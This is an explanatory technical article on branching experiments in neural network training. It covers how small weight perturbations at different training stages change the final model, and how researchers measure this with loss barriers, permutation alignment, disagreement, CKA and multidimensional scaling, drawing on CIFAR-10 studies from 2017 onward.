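# How small weight perturbations during training branch the optimisation path and change the final model

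## Training as a path through weight space

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A network that sorts photographs takes in pixel values, passes them through layers that multiply, add and threshold them, and outputs a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the right label tends to get the highest score. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a change made partway through can affect every later step. To study this, a researcher can pause training, copy the network, change the copy's weights very slightly, and train both to the end. The two final networks are sometimes nearly identical and sometimes different but about equally good.

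### Weights, loss and updates

The loss measures how wrong the network currently is during training. It is high when the network's scores are far from the correct labels and close to zero when they match. In the training cycle described in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the network processes a group of labelled examples, and the training program compares each prediction with its label and adds up the differences to get the loss for the group.

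Calculus then supplies the gradient: for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The gradient points uphill, so training moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction. One such move is an update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that scales each step. Suppose a toy network has a single weight w, which starts at 0, with loss (w − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is −6, so the first update moves w to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the second moves w to 1.08. The steps shrink as w approaches 3. If the learning rate were too high, w would jump back and forth past 3, and if it were too low, w would approach 3 very slowly.

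An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Much of the work on perturbed training uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks are mostly convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights across the image to apply the same pattern detector at every position. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train.

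Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 188,810 weights, which is tiny by present standards. Any setting of those weights is a point in a space of 188,810 dimensions. The loss surface assigns each point a height equal to the training loss there, and training follows a path across this surface. The path starts high, where the untrained network does no better than guessing, and each update moves it a short step downhill according to the slope at the current point. The update rule doesn't depend on the surface further away, which is one reason to suspect that a small displacement might matter. If the displacement puts the path on the other side of a ridge, even a low one, the path meets different slopes from then on.

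Informally, a basin is a wide region of low loss. Two networks are in the same basin if the loss doesn't rise along the straight line between them. The picture of valleys and ridges comes from surfaces with two horizontal directions and may mislead in 188,810 dimensions, but the straight-line test makes sense in any number.

### One update per epoch, or five hundred

Batch gradient descent computes the gradient for each update from all 50,000 training images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of them, say 100. The gradient from a small batch equals the gradient over the whole set on average, but any particular batch will be off in some direction, so an SGD path jitters where a batch gradient descent path moves smoothly.

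The two methods also run at very different speeds when the unit is the epoch:

- SGD with batches of 100 makes 50,000 ÷ 100 = 500 updates in one epoch.
- Batch gradient descent makes one.

With 500 mini-batches per epoch, SGD updates the weights 500 times in an epoch and batch gradient descent updates them once, although both process every image once and need about the same computation. Fifty epochs of batch gradient descent therefore contain as many updates as a tenth of an epoch of SGD, and 400 epochs, the length of one run in Liao and Poggio's memo, contain fewer updates than one epoch of SGD. Matching the number of updates does not make the methods equivalent, since the learning rates may differ and the batch gradient is more accurate, but "early" and "late" in training are hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

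The same arithmetic explains why almost everyone trains with SGD or one of its variants. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* uses the example of ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images. Training for 90 epochs with batches of 256 takes 450,000 updates. The same number of full-batch updates would take 450,000 passes over the data instead of 90, or 5,000 times as much computation. Batch gradient descent is now used mainly in research, because it follows the slope of the training loss with no sampling error.

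### Where the randomness comes in

Batch gradient descent is deterministic, so two runs with the same starting weights and learning rate follow the same path. SGD as people normally run it is not deterministic, and neither are most of the refinements used with it. The randomness that differs between runs is called training noise, and it comes from a few sources.

The most obvious source of variation between training runs is batch order. The training program shuffles the images, usually again for each epoch, and the shuffle determines which 100 images produce each update. Data augmentation adds more variation by randomly altering each image before use, for instance by flipping or shifting it, so the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice. For language models, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists batch order and dropout masks (random choices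 of which units to switch off during an update) among the small disturbances present in every training run.

All of these are pseudorandom. The program draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a chosen number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same shuffles and flips. Fixing the seeds therefore lets an experimenter replay a noisy run and makes SGD as deterministic as batch gradient descent.

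Variation from hardware is harder to control because it has no random seed. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in an order that can vary. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. The experimenter can only switch the variation on or off, and switching it off reduced speed by about 15% with the library in that test. Even batch gradient descent is therefore strictly deterministic only on a machine that adds in a fixed order, because its gradient is a sum over 50,000 images.

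A run that repeats exactly on one machine may still come out differently on another. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights using the same order of addition, rounding convention and stream of random numbers on every kind of processor, so that outsiders could replay any single step and get the same result bit for bit. Most perturbation experiments only need runs to repeat on one machine, because both copies run on the same equipment.

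AdamW, the optimiser used to train most language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares and uses them to shape each step. Two networks with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps, as Liu and colleagues point out, so an exact copy of a run must include the averages as well as the weights. The weights after training depend only on this starting state and the training noise. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this. If the noise is held fixed, any difference between two final networks must come from a difference between their starting states.

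### Why so many weight settings will do

Training starts from a random point in weight space. Before the first update, a program draws each weight from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, commonly with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron (one unit of a layer, with its own incoming weights). The weights are random so that neurons in the same layer can develop differently. If they all began with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same gradients and stay identical throughout training, and a layer of 500 neurons could do no more than a single neuron.

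Two ordinary runs start from different points and are subject to different noise, but they reach much the same accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points across 4,000 runs of 64 epochs with everything random. When only the initial weights varied, with data order and augmentation fixed, the standard deviation was 0.158. Any one source of noise is nearly enough to produce the whole spread, so their effects do not simply add up. The narrow spread suggests that the loss surface has many good endpoints for training.

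An overparametrised network has more weights than training examples, so many different weight settings can fit the training data, just as the single equation x + y = 1 has a whole line of solutions. Liao and Poggio count one equation for each of 50,000 training images, with 188,810 unknowns. If the equations have any solution, the solutions should form a set with at least 188,810 − 50,000 = 138,810 dimensions. The algebra is rigorous only when polynomials replace the network's thresholding units, and it counts complex solutions as well as real ones, so for an actual network it is a guide and not a proof.

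Suppose a classifier gives the correct class the strictly highest score on every training image. Because the scores vary continuously with the weights, any small enough change to the weights, in any direction, leaves every label correct. The solution is therefore surrounded in weight space by solutions with the same training accuracy.

There is also a kind of multiplicity that has nothing to do with spare capacity. Consider a network with one hidden layer between input and output. Its output is a sum over the hidden neurons,

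f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights of neuron j, σ is the thresholding function and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Renumber the neurons, carrying each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, and the function is exactly the same, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out in a line of algebra. The point in weight space, however, has moved, possibly a long way.

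Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, produces a copy of the network that computes the same function. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 factorial orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the count for ResNet-50, a standard residual network, at about 10^55,109, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many other symmetries. For example, with the common ReLU activation function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the function the network computes.

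Reordering also shows how two networks with low loss can have high loss between them. For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden neurons that use the same threshold function as before. The first neuron passes on x₁ and has outgoing weight 1, and the second passes on x₂ and has outgoing weight −1. A copy with the neurons swapped computes the same function. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, each outgoing weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the midpoint network always outputs zero. If the original has a low loss, the two copies sit in separate basins with a rise in loss between them. The height of that rise, called the loss barrier, is the standard way to tell whether two trained networks ended up in the same basin. Because reordering changes the weights without changing the outputs, a large distance between two sets of weights is weak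 evidence that the networks behave differently.

### The question and the basic experiment

The loss surface has many good endpoints, so a small change to the weights during training could lead a run to a different one, and the effect could depend on when the change is made. Comparing ordinary SGD runs cannot test this, because their noise never stops. Two runs may drift apart because different batches keep pushing them apart, or because training amplifies even a small difference present at a sensitive moment. Changing the weights once, then training the changed and unchanged copies identically, separates the two explanations.

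Whether a small perturbation leads a run to a different solution also matters in practice. People sometimes merge two trained networks by averaging their weights, which works only if the loss does not rise between them. Others combine the predictions of several networks and want them to make different mistakes, so a perturbation that leads to a different solution is useful.

In a branching experiment, researchers train a network up to a chosen moment and copy it. They add a small amount of random noise, called a perturbation, to the weights of one copy and leave the other unchanged. They then train both copies to the end, ideally on the same batches in the same order, and compare the final networks. Each run that continues from the copied weights is called a branch.

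## How a branching experiment is run and measured

Kwok and colleagues' 2025 version of the experiment fits in five steps. A prime marks the perturbed copy.

1. Choose a starting state θ₀, either random weights or a network that someone has already trained on another task.
2. Train it for t updates, which gives θₜ.
3. Copy the network and perturb the copy: θₜ′ = θₜ + σε, where ε is a random vector of standard length and σ sets the size.
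4. Train both networks to update T with identical training noise.
5. Compute a dissimilarity d(θ_T, θ_T′).

Repeating this for many values of t and σ shows when a network is sensitive and how large a perturbation must be to change the outcome. The copy in step 3 must include the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator.

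T, the number of training updates, also has to be large enough for both networks to learn the task. If both are still close to guessing, a mixture of the two can't do much worse than they do, so a small rise in loss between them means little. Kwok and colleagues trained their standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 updates with batches of 128 images, or 64 epochs, which brought the training loss below 0.15 on average.

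### Same noise or fresh noise after the copy

An older design has no weight perturbation. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k updates, made two copies, and then trained each copy with its own random batch order and augmentation. If the two final networks were linearly connected, they called the network stable to SGD noise at step k. This tests whether a network at that point will end up in the same basin whichever shuffle of the data it gets.

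The final gap in this design mixes the effect of the continuing noise with any amplification by training, and Liu and colleagues write the two contributions as a sum. For small differences, the gap after K updates is roughly

Δₜ₊ₖ ≈ Φ Δₜ + Σⱼ Φⱼ dⱼ

where Δₜ is the gap at the moment of copying, dⱼ is the new push at update j, and the matrices Φ and Φⱼ describe how the remaining updates stretch or shrink a gap. With identical noise every dⱼ is zero, and only the initial perturbation remains. With fresh noise Δₜ is zero and the pushes never stop.

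As a hypothetical example, suppose training shrinks every gap between two copies by 1% per update, so it is stable. A one-off gap of size 1 falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 updates. But if fresh noise adds a push of size 0.1 in an unrelated direction at every update, the copies settle about 0.7 apart. A researcher who ran only the fresh-noise design would find two different sets of weights and could not tell whether training had amplified the noise.

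The single-perturbation design also allows perturbations much smaller or larger than training noise. If ordinary noise no longer moves a network out of its basin, the researcher can raise σ until the perturbation does. Kwok and colleagues argue that a single perturbation gives a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training. To test this, they set the perturbation to the size of the noise in one SGD update and reran the fresh-noise design for comparison. The single perturbation produced lower barriers, as they predicted.

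Other experiments use the same design but vary a different factor. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) fixes the SGD noise, so any instability must come from differences in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the name "forked-run experiment" for any experiment in which two or more runs continue from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. Networks can also be compared before training ends. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), Zhou, Yang and colleagues perturbed at one time and compared the networks at a range of later times, which shows whether and when they diverge.

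All of these designs share a confound. A branch made late has fewer updates left, so it might end close to the other copy only because it had less time to diverge. Frankle and colleagues controlled for this by restarting the learning-rate schedule after the copy and training every pair for the full T updates, however late the copy was made. The results were indistinguishable from those of the shorter runs.

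Frankle and colleagues averaged each measurement over three random initialisations with three data orders each. Liu and colleagues ran 364 pairs but warn against treating them all as independent, because many perturbed the same checkpoint by different amounts or in different places. Their evidence that the pattern recurs in their small model comes from three separate training runs.

### Checking that unperturbed copies stay identical

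In the same-noise design, setting σ to zero should produce no difference between the two copies. Kwok and colleagues ran this check with the same seeds in both and deterministic computation switched on, and the final networks were identical. Any difference would point to a flaw in the setup, such as a random generator that had fallen out of step or an optimiser average that had not been copied.

The arithmetic must be exactly reproducible across the two copies, because a rounding error is itself a tiny perturbation. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding from the 2021 paper *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that changing one bit of the initial weights can lead to a vastly different final model. If the hardware rounds differently in the two copies, the experiment has an extra perturbation of unknown size at every update.

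Training runs with the same seeds can still differ. *Reproducible by Seed?* lists two sources of this variation in the software frameworks. One is automatic tuning, in which a library tries several ways of doing a calculation and keeps the fastest, which may change from run to run. The other is atomic operations, in which threads add to a shared total in no fixed order.

The PyTorch framework has a deterministic mode that swaps in repeatable operations and stops with an error where none exists. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), this mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. Batch size can also change the order of addition, because it changes how many rows a processor sums at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two processor models may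 choose different routines for the same calculation. Both copies should therefore share a processor type, software version and batch size, and the researcher should repeat the zero-perturbation check whenever any of these changes. If exact repetition is impossible, the researcher can train several unperturbed copies and count only differences well above the spread among those copies.

Rounding can also erase a perturbation. Changing a weight of 0.05 by one part in 100,000 moves it by 0.0000005. A 32-bit format keeps this change because the numbers it can represent near 0.05 are about 0.000000004 apart. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the spacing is about 0.00024, so rounding removes the change. Liu and colleagues therefore measure the size of each perturbation after storing the perturbed weights in the training format.

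The two networks should also be compared right after the perturbation, before training resumes, when they should have almost the same loss and almost no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that both the distance and the barrier were negligible then, so the gaps they measured at the end had grown during training.

### Kinds of perturbation

Liao and Poggio scaled Gaussian noise to each layer's weights as they stood at the moment of branching. Each weight w in the layer became

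w′ = w + r S z

where S is the standard deviation of the layer's current weights, z is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r sets the strength. They used values of r from 0.01 to 1. In a layer with S = 0.05, a perturbation of 0.25 S shifts a typical weight by about 0.0125.

Kwok and colleagues scaled their Gaussian noise to the network's initialisation instead. They draw the noise from the distribution that supplied the starting weights, with variance 2/n for a neuron with n inputs, and multiply it by σ:

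w′ = w + σ √(2/n) z

A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and 32 input channels has n = 3 × 3 × 32 = 288, so its weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.083. Setting σ = 0.01 gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00083. In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues did not perturb biases or normalisation weights, because these start at fixed constants and so have no initial spread to set the scale of the noise.

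The two scalings agree at initialisation but diverge as the weights change. If a layer's standard deviation doubles during training, noise of 0.01 S also doubles, while noise at σ = 0.01 stays the same. Comparing early and late perturbations therefore requires choosing whether "the same size" means the same in absolute terms or relative to the current weights. The relative measure is easier to justify for layers followed by batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal to a standard range. Doubling all the weights of such a layer leaves its normalised output unchanged, so an absolute distance there has little meaning.

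Gaussian noise points in no particular direction. To test a direction that training might actually take, Kwok and colleagues also used the gradient of one random batch of b examples:

ε̂ = (1/b) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example xᵢ with label yᵢ. The vector ε̂ is rescaled to the same length as the Gaussian noise, multiplied by σ, and added to the weights. Apart from momentum and the sign, this amounts to one extra SGD update with σ in place of the learning rate.

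The two kinds of noise differ in direction even when they have equal length. In a space of p dimensions, the cosine between a random Gaussian vector and any fixed direction is typically around 1/√p in size, or about 0.002 for the 188,810 weights of Liao and Poggio's network. Almost none of a Gaussian perturbation therefore lies along any one steep direction of the loss surface, whereas a batch gradient lies largely along steep directions.

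The smallest perturbation changes a single weight. Kwok and colleagues multiply the noise by a mask of zeros and ones, then rescale it to match the initial spread of the weights that remain. With only one weight left, the rescaled noise is plus or minus √(2/n), so the weight moves by σ√(2/n). At σ = 0.0001 in the layer above, that is a change of about 0.000008. In a network with a million weights, this perturbation is about a thousand times shorter than one that applies the same σ to every weight. They preferred perturbing fewer weights to lowering σ further, because numerical error made the results unreliable at smaller values of σ.

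Liu and colleagues perturb the optimiser's memory as well as the weights. They take one component v, either the weights or one of AdamW's two running averages, and set

v′ = v + ε ‖v‖ z/‖z‖

where z is now a whole vector of Gaussian noise and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The change then has length ε relative to v, whatever the units of v, with ε between 0.000001 and 0.0001. For the average of squared gradients they also raise any negative entry to zero, since a square can't be negative.

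### How large is a perturbation of 0.25 S?

The multiplier r is easy to state and hard to picture. It becomes clearer as an angle between the old and new weights of a layer. Suppose the layer has N weights with mean zero. Its weight vector w then has squared length N S². The noise has squared length close to r² N S², and since noise and weights are unrelated, their inner product is close to zero. So

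cos(w, w′) ≈ N S² / (√N S × √N S √(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²)

Cosine dissimilarity is one minus this cosine, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

| Noise | Cosine | Cosine dissimilarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 S | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 S | 0.995 | 0.005 | 5.7° |
| 0.25 S | 0.970 | 0.03 | 14° |
| 0.5 S | 0.894 | 0.11 | 27° |
| 1 S | 0.707 | 0.29 | 45° |

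For small r the dissimilarity is about r²/2, so reducing the noise tenfold reduces the dissimilarity a hundredfold. Noise of 0.01 S gives a dissimilarity of only about 0.00005, so if two branches that started that close end up 0.1 apart, training produced almost all of the gap. Noise of 1 S is hardly a small change, since it is as long as the weight vector itself. If the layer's weights have a nonzero mean, the angle is somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

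### Distances between weights

The most direct way to compare two final networks is to measure the Euclidean distance between their weights, ‖θ_T − θ_T′‖. Frankle and colleagues doubt that this distance has a clear interpretation, because it has no fixed relationship to what the networks compute or to the loss surface between them. In their experiments, it remained large even for pairs that were linearly connected.

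The distance between two vectors is easier to interpret when divided by the length of the reference vector. Liu and colleagues do this for weights, gradients and updates. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so a relative distance near √2 ≈ 1.41 between two updates of similar size means that the branches are now moving in unrelated directions. A relative distance of 0.04 means that they are taking almost the same step.

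Liao and Poggio chose cosine dissimilarity because it ignores vector length, which suits networks with batch normalisation. Zhou and colleagues compute it on all the weights joined into one vector, so a very large layer can dominate the result and hide a change in a small one. Liao and Poggio plot each layer separately. Reordered neurons distort cosine dissimilarity just as badly as they do Euclidean distance.

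### The loss barrier

The loss barrier measures the surface between the two networks. For any number α between 0 and 1, averaging the weights in the proportions α and 1 − α produces a new network, which a researcher can run on the data like any other. The barrier is the largest rise in loss above a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

B = max over α of [ L(αθ_T + (1 − α)θ_T′) − αL(θ_T) − (1 − α)L(θ_T′) ]

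Take two invented networks with losses of 0.14 and 0.10.

| α | Loss of the blended network | Straight line between endpoints | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.62, more than four times the loss of either endpoint, so these networks are in different basins.

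Many papers, including the one by Frankle and colleagues and Crisostomi's *Model Merging* (2026), subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses at every α. This gives the same result as the formula above when the endpoints have equal loss. If the loss instead rises evenly from 0.10 at one endpoint to 0.30 at the other, it never goes above the straight line between them, so the formula above gives a barrier of zero. The averaging formula gives 0.10, because the highest loss is 0.10 above the average. Kwok and colleagues prefer the straight-line version because it follows from the definition of a convex function, one that never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In most branching experiments, the two networks end with nearly the same loss, so the choice makes no practical difference.

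Experiments estimate the maximum over a grid of α values. Kwok and colleagues use 11 evenly spaced points and Frankle and colleagues use 30. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses intervals of 0.1 for image models. A grid can only underestimate the peak. In the example above, a grid without the midpoint would give 0.25. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak usually falls near the middle, so a coarse grid that includes α = 0.5 rarely underestimates the peak by much.

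Researchers often measure barrier heights in different units or on different data. Kwok and colleagues report cross-entropy on the training data, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Frankle and colleagues report classification error and call a network stable if the error rises by less than 2 percentage points, a margin that allows for noise. Zhou and colleagues measure loss on test images. A network that has memorised its training data has almost no training loss, so its loss has more room to rise on the training data than on the test data. Kwok and colleagues found slightly lower barriers in test error.

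At test time, batch normalisation uses averages recorded during training, but a blended network has none of its own. With the wrong averages, the network may perform badly for reasons unrelated to the loss surface. The remedy is to recompute them with an extra pass over data at every α. Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem by using layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each example, and accepted slightly lower accuracy.

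The barrier covers only the straight line between two networks, so networks with a high barrier may still be connected by a curved path of low loss. Earlier work found such paths between networks trained from different random starts. The barrier also records only the worst point on the line, so it misses improvements elsewhere. In *BUMP*, Kiss and colleagues blended about 10% of one trained network into another after aligning their neurons, and test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average in their wide ResNet-20s. Two networks with a barrier of zero can still behave differently, since they can have the same average loss while making mistakes on different images.

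### The barrier after permutation alignment

A difference in neuron order can produce a barrier on its own, so a researcher may reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then measure the barrier again.

Kwok and colleagues use the matching algorithms from *Git Re-Basin*, which Crisostomi sets out in detail. Weight matching searches for the order of neurons in each layer that maximises the overlap between the two networks' weights, measured as the sum of the products of corresponding weights. Suppose two neurons in network A have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their counterparts in network B have (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.2). In the existing order, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. With B's neurons swapped, it is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so the algorithm swaps them, along with their outgoing weights.

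Matching the neurons in a single layer is a standard assignment problem that can be solved exactly. In a deep network the layers interact, because reordering one layer's neurons rearranges the next layer's inputs, and no efficient method is known for finding the best combination. The algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time and may end with a poor matching. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons with similar outputs, rather than comparing weights.

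The barrier measured after alignment is an upper bound on the barrier that the best possible reordering would give. If alignment removes most of the barrier, the branches differed mostly in neuron order. If the barrier stays high, the networks may compute different functions, or the search may have missed a better reordering. Alignment did not lower the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' ResNets. They lean towards the first explanation, because the same algorithm does lower barriers between networks trained from different starts. On their pretrained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the algorithm left every neuron in place, so it is a weaker test there. Transformers also have symmetries besides reordering, and the alignment method in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity* searches over some of them.

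### Comparing what the networks do

Disagreement skips the weights and counts answers. With m test examples and predictions f(x) and f′(x), it is the share on which the two networks differ:

D = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f′(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. Neuron order doesn't affect the result, but accuracy does, because two networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong. If each is wrong on 11% of 10,000 test images, they can differ on at most 2,200. Frankle and colleagues compare disagreement with this maximum for a set of pruned ResNet-20s. Pairs with 11% error differed on about 1,100 images, half of the maximum, while pairs with 8.5% error differed on about 350, or 21% of their maximum of 1,700. Comparing only the raw counts would mix the fall in error with the change in agreement.

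For language models, Liu and colleagues compare the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a text. Loss is a poor substitute because it may hardly change when the most probable token does. Suppose a network gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and its twin gives them 0.30 and 0.31. The most probable token has changed, but if the first candidate is correct, the loss rises only from 1.17 to 1.20. Over thousands of positions, small rises and falls like this largely cancel. The most probable token stays the same if every score moves by less than half the gap between the top two, so changes are concentrated where those two scores were nearly equal.

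Disagreement has the opposite weakness, because it does not change when a network goes from 99% to 55% confidence in the same answer. So Liu and colleagues also report a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full lists of probabilities and is zero only when they match. For longer outputs, they count how many generated passages stay identical. This is a strict test, because one changed token alters the context for every later token.

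Representational similarity compares the networks' internal signals. Kwok and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA). They feed the same 1,000 inputs to both networks and record the outputs of the last residual or attention block, with one row per input, in matrices X and Y. From X they compute K = XXᵀ, a 1,000 by 1,000 table of how similar the first network's internal responses are for each pair of inputs, and from Y they compute the corresponding table M. After centring both tables, so that a constant offset doesn't count, the comparison is a cosine between them:

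CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

Angular CKA takes the arccosine of the similarity, which gives a distance from 0 for identical patterns to π/2 for unrelated ones. If two networks treat frogs as similar to toads and unlike trucks, to the same degree, their similarity tables XXᵀ match even if different neurons carry the information. Reordering neurons shuffles the columns of X but leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so CKA needs no alignment step. For the same reason, it cannot show whether two networks share a basin, because a network and its reordered copy have a distance of 0 but may still have a high barrier between them. CKA also depends on the chosen inputs and covers one layer at a time, so comparing an earlier layer will miss a difference that arises only in the final layer, which turns internal signals into labels.

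### Drawing the branches with multidimensional scaling

The measures so far each compare two networks. To show many checkpoints from several branches at once, Liao and Poggio used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which takes the distance between every pair of checkpoints and places the checkpoints on a plane so that the distances between them roughly match the originals.

Their version, called strain-based or classical MDS, first turns distances into inner products. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between checkpoints i and j, it computes

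bᵢⱼ = −½ (dᵢⱼ² − mᵢ − mⱼ + m)

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the averages of the squared distances in rows i and j of the table, and m is the average of the whole table. For ordinary straight-line distances, bᵢⱼ is exactly the inner product of the two points as measured from the centre of the cloud. The algorithm then finds the two directions that account for most of these inner products, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and uses them as the axes of the plot. The strain is the squared error that remains. Three checkpoints at mutual distances of 3, 4 and 5 come out as a perfect right-angled triangle, because three points always fit on a plane. Hundreds of checkpoints from a space of many thousands of dimensions generally do not, so the picture is a compromise.

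The axes of an MDS plot have no inherent meaning, because rotating or flipping the plot preserves every distance. Adding checkpoints can also move the existing ones, since the centre of the cloud changes. Liao and Poggio ran MDS again on the later stages of their SGD experiment, where the first plot was too crowded to read, so a checkpoint's positions in the two plots can't be compared.

Liao and Poggio measured distance by cosine dissimilarity, which makes small gaps harder to see on a plot because, for vectors of equal length, it is proportional to the square of the straight-line distance. Perturbations of 0.01 S and 1 S turn a layer's weights by 0.6° and 45°, a ratio of about 80, but their cosine dissimilarities differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. On a plot that shows both, the smaller perturbation would overlap the checkpoint it came from. Liao and Poggio report that Euclidean distance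 gave qualitatively similar pictures.

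## The 2017 CIFAR-10 experiments with stochastic and batch gradient descent

Branching experiments of this kind go back at least to 2017, when Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio of MIT posted a memo on the loss surface of overparametrised networks. The memo circulated as *Theory of Deep Learning II* and also, with the authors in the other order, as *Theory II* (Poggio and Liao, 2017). A shorter journal version, *Theory II* (Poggio and Liao, 2018), uses the name "branching experiment". Liao and Poggio used branches mainly to find out what the loss surface looks like. Later researchers seem to have arrived at the method separately. Kwok and colleagues credit the copying procedure to Frankle and colleagues and don't cite the memo, although its batch gradient descent experiment is close to their own.

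The network has five layers of weights, all convolutional with 3 by 3 filters, and batch normalisation between the hidden layers. The filters move two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height of its input. The network has no pooling layers or ResNet-style shortcut connections. In the memo, the input image is layer 1, so "layer 2" in the plots is the first layer of weights.

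The network has 188,810 weights, almost four for each of the 50,000 training images. Poggio and Liao used no data augmentation, so every epoch uses the same images and the loss surface stays fixed. The network reaches zero training error but misclassifies about 32% of the test images, compared with about 11% for the ResNet-20s that Kwok and colleagues trained on the same dataset.

### Twelve stages of SGD

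In the SGD experiment, Poggio and Liao split training into 12 stages of 10 epochs, with batches of 100 images and a learning rate of 0.01. Each stage began from one network, P, and consisted of eight parallel runs:

- Runs 1 to 4 started from P itself.
- Runs 5 to 8 started from a copy of P with Gaussian noise of 0.01 S added to every layer, where S is the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

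In stage 1, P was the untrained network. In each later stage, P was the endpoint of run 1 from the previous stage. The experiment consisted of 96 runs of 5,000 updates each, and the main line through it was 120 epochs long.

All eight runs in a stage generally ended at different weights. The memo reports that repeating any SGD run "almost always leads to a slightly different model", and this includes runs 1 to 4, which had the same starting weights and differed only in batch order. The spread among the perturbed runs therefore can't be attributed to the weight noise, since each of them also had its own random batches. Batch order can have a large effect on its own. Frankle and colleagues later trained copies of one untrained ResNet-20 with different batch orders and augmentation, and found that a network with weights midway between those of the trained copies did no better than random guessing.

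The design would have been more informative if run 5 had reused the batch order of run 1, run 6 that of run 2, and so on, because the weight noise would then have been the only difference within each pair. Alternatively, the existing runs could support a statistical comparison. According to the plot labels in the 2018 version, the perturbed group is a single perturbed point trained four times, so each stage contains two groups of four runs, with identical starting weights within a group. That gives 12 pairs of runs from the same group and 16 pairs from different groups. If the weight noise mattered beyond the effect of batch order, the pairs from different groups should end further apart. The memo plots the runs but doesn't report these distances, and noise as small as 0.01 S may well have been undetectable this way.

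The experiment gives better evidence on how far the weights move. Later stages changed them much less than early ones, even though every stage had the same number of updates. The 2018 version takes this as a sign that the network was settling into a small basin. The small movement also limits what the late runs can show about sensitivity. Two runs that each stay within a distance D of their starting point P can't end more than 2D apart, whatever the surface around them looks like, so late runs end close together partly because none of them goes far.

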